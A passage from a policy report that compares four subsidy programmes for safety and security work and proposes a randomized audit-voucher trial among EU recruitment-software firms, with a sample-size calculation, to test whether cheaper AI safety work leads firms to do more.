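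The closest parallel in AI is a filter that an upstream provider turns on for every customer. Like the bakery, a downstream firm would be protected without choosing a product or installing anything. But a filter sometimes refuses harmless requests, and some firms would turn it off for that reason if the provider let them. Encryption hardly makes a website worse, so the high share of encrypted connections probably overstates how widely firms would use free filters.

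### What each firm stood to gain

The four programmes lowered different costs, and most of them offered firms a benefit besides safety.

| Programme | What became cheaper | What the firm gained | Pressure from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy audits | Finding out what to change | Lower energy bills | None to carry out the projects |
| Ohio grants | Buying equipment | Fewer injuries, possibly lower insurance premiums | The insurer checked the installation and required two years of reports |
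| British tax relief | Doing research | New products and patents | None to do research |
| Let's Encrypt | The certificate and the work of installing it | More privacy for visitors | Public concern about surveillance |

Firms that received free advice still had to do most of the work, and they rejected nearly half of the advice. This matters for AI because audits, compliance checkers and free tests also mainly identify problems. The British and Ohio programmes paid for part of the work. Their results look better, but the three studies measure such different things that their percentages can't be used to rank the programmes.

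The encryption case suggests that firms will adopt a safeguard that benefits them little if it takes them almost no effort. The owner of a small site had little financial reason to protect visitors' privacy and would probably not have spent a day on it, but that no longer mattered once the hosting company did the work. The firm's own gain should matter much more for a measure that takes staff time at every firm, such as checking whether software ranks applicants fairly.

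Ohio's insurer attached conditions to its money. Its consultants helped plan each project and checked that the employer had completed it, and the employer then reported injuries every quarter. Wurzelbacher and colleagues think this process may have made employers pay more attention to safety in general. If so, an AI programme that only gave firms money would achieve less than one that also sent somebody to inspect the product.

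None of these cases tests the prediction that, when the law already requires more safety work than firms would choose, lowering its cost saves them money but doesn't lead them to do more. Factories could refuse the energy projects, and no British company had to do research to keep selling its products. From December 2027, the AI Act will require safety work from makers of recruitment software in the EU. The four studies are therefore a better guide to voluntary safety work than to work the Act requires.

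These four programmes may also give too favourable a picture, because all of them ran for years and attracted researchers. A programme that nobody used would probably have closed early and left little data. The clearest failures among the four are partial ones, namely the rejected energy projects and the unused certificates. In both cases the government or a charity had made the help free, but recipients still had to do the work of acting on it.

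### A lottery for audit vouchers

Researchers could give audit vouchers to randomly chosen small AI firms to test whether firms do more when safety becomes cheaper. Similar experiments are possible with companies. The systematic review *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* lists a 2012 trial in Ontario that randomly assigned factories to receive safety consultations or inspections.

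An AI trial could use makers of recruitment software, because an outsider can measure whether their products are fair. It might work like this:

1. Several hundred firms apply for help with an audit and agree to let researchers test their products at any time over the next two years.
2. Before the draw, the researchers record how many safety tests each firm runs, how many hours its staff spend on them and which faults they correct.
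3. The researchers then test every product themselves. They submit pairs of identical applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and measure the gap between the scores.
4. A lottery gives one group a €20,000 voucher for an outside audit, a second group the same amount in cash, and a third group nothing.
5. Testers who don't know which firms won repeat the measurements after six, twelve and twenty-four months.

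The voucher is worth close to the €18,200 that the Commission's 2020 study expected an outside examination to cost. The cash group is needed because a voucher both makes an audit cheaper and leaves the firm with more money. If firms given cash improve their products just as much, the problem was a general shortage of money rather than the price of audits. If only the voucher works, a government would do better to pay for audits than to cut these firms' taxes.

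Measuring the gap between names avoids two weaknesses of the earlier studies. The researchers don't have to trust the firm's own account of its safety work, and relabelled spending can't improve the result. The records of staff time are still necessary, because they show whether firms did less testing once somebody else paid for an audit. Together, the measurements could separate several explanations:

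| Outside audits | Firm's own tests | Gap between names | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | As many or more | Smaller | Cheaper audits led to more safety work and a fairer product |
| More | Fewer | Unchanged | The audit replaced the firm's own work |
| More | As many | Unchanged | The firm received a report but corrected little |
| No change | No change | Unchanged | The price of audits wasn't what held the firm back |

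The trial has to be large enough to detect a realistic effect. A common rule of thumb for the number of firms in each group is:

n = 16 · p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the share of firms that do something, such as correct a known fault, averaged across the two groups, and d is the difference between the two groups' shares. The rule gives researchers about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If 40% of firms without a voucher corrected the fault and 55% of firms with one did, the trial would need about 177 firms per group. The vouchers would cost about €3.5 million.

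If AI firms responded as weakly as the factories would to a halving of project costs, the difference would be only six points. The trial would then need about 1,090 firms per group, or nearly 3,300 in all. That is almost half of the roughly 7,000 smaller firms the Commission expects to make high-risk systems, and many of those don't make recruitment software. A trial of realistic size could therefore detect a large effect but might miss a small one. Score gaps would help, because they vary by degree and so give more information than a yes-or-no answer.

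If an audit finds a fault in a rented model and the supplier corrects it, firms without vouchers that rent the same model benefit too. This would make the two groups look more alike, so the trial would understate the audits' effect. The researchers would have to record which model each firm uses and trace where each correction came from.

If the lottery took place early in 2027, researchers could also test the effect of a legal requirement by comparing the groups before and after the high-risk duties start in December 2027. If voucher winners were ahead in November 2027 but level with the other firms a year later, that would suggest that the law had brought the others up to the same level, and that vouchers would now mostly save firms money. Researchers would need to look separately at products that were already on sale, because those products are exempt from the new duties.

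Without a lottery, researchers could copy the British method and compare firms just above and below a size limit. The amended AI Act sets such a limit for its simpler quality management system. But many other support programmes use the same limit, so a difference between firms on either side could have several causes. The British limit avoided this problem because it applied only to the research relief. The European system would also make safety cheaper and lighten firms' duties at the same time, so researchers would have to test the products as well as count the savings.

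### Developers too few for a lottery

Frontier developers are too few and too different from one another for a trial like this, but researchers could still randomize within one company. If a developer planned 40 safety evaluations over a year, a public fund could pay outsiders to run 20 of them, chosen at random. Embedded evaluators could then see whether the company's own staff did more work on the risks the outsiders covered, did the same as before, or moved to other projects.

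That would show whether outside help replaces the company's own safety work, but it wouldn't show whether the company uses the time it saves to release a more powerful model sooner. To study this, researchers would need regular figures for the computing and staff each developer devotes to safety and to capabilities, along with its planned launch dates. They could then look for changes after a new safety method became available. Developers guard these figures closely, and would probably give them only to an auditor or regulator that kept them confidential.

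Even with complete records, the comparison would be difficult because the leading developers watch one another. If one of them received a cheaper safety method and launched earlier, its rivals might hurry too. Their behavior would then no longer show what would have happened without the cheaper method, and there are no frontier developers outside the race to compare them with.
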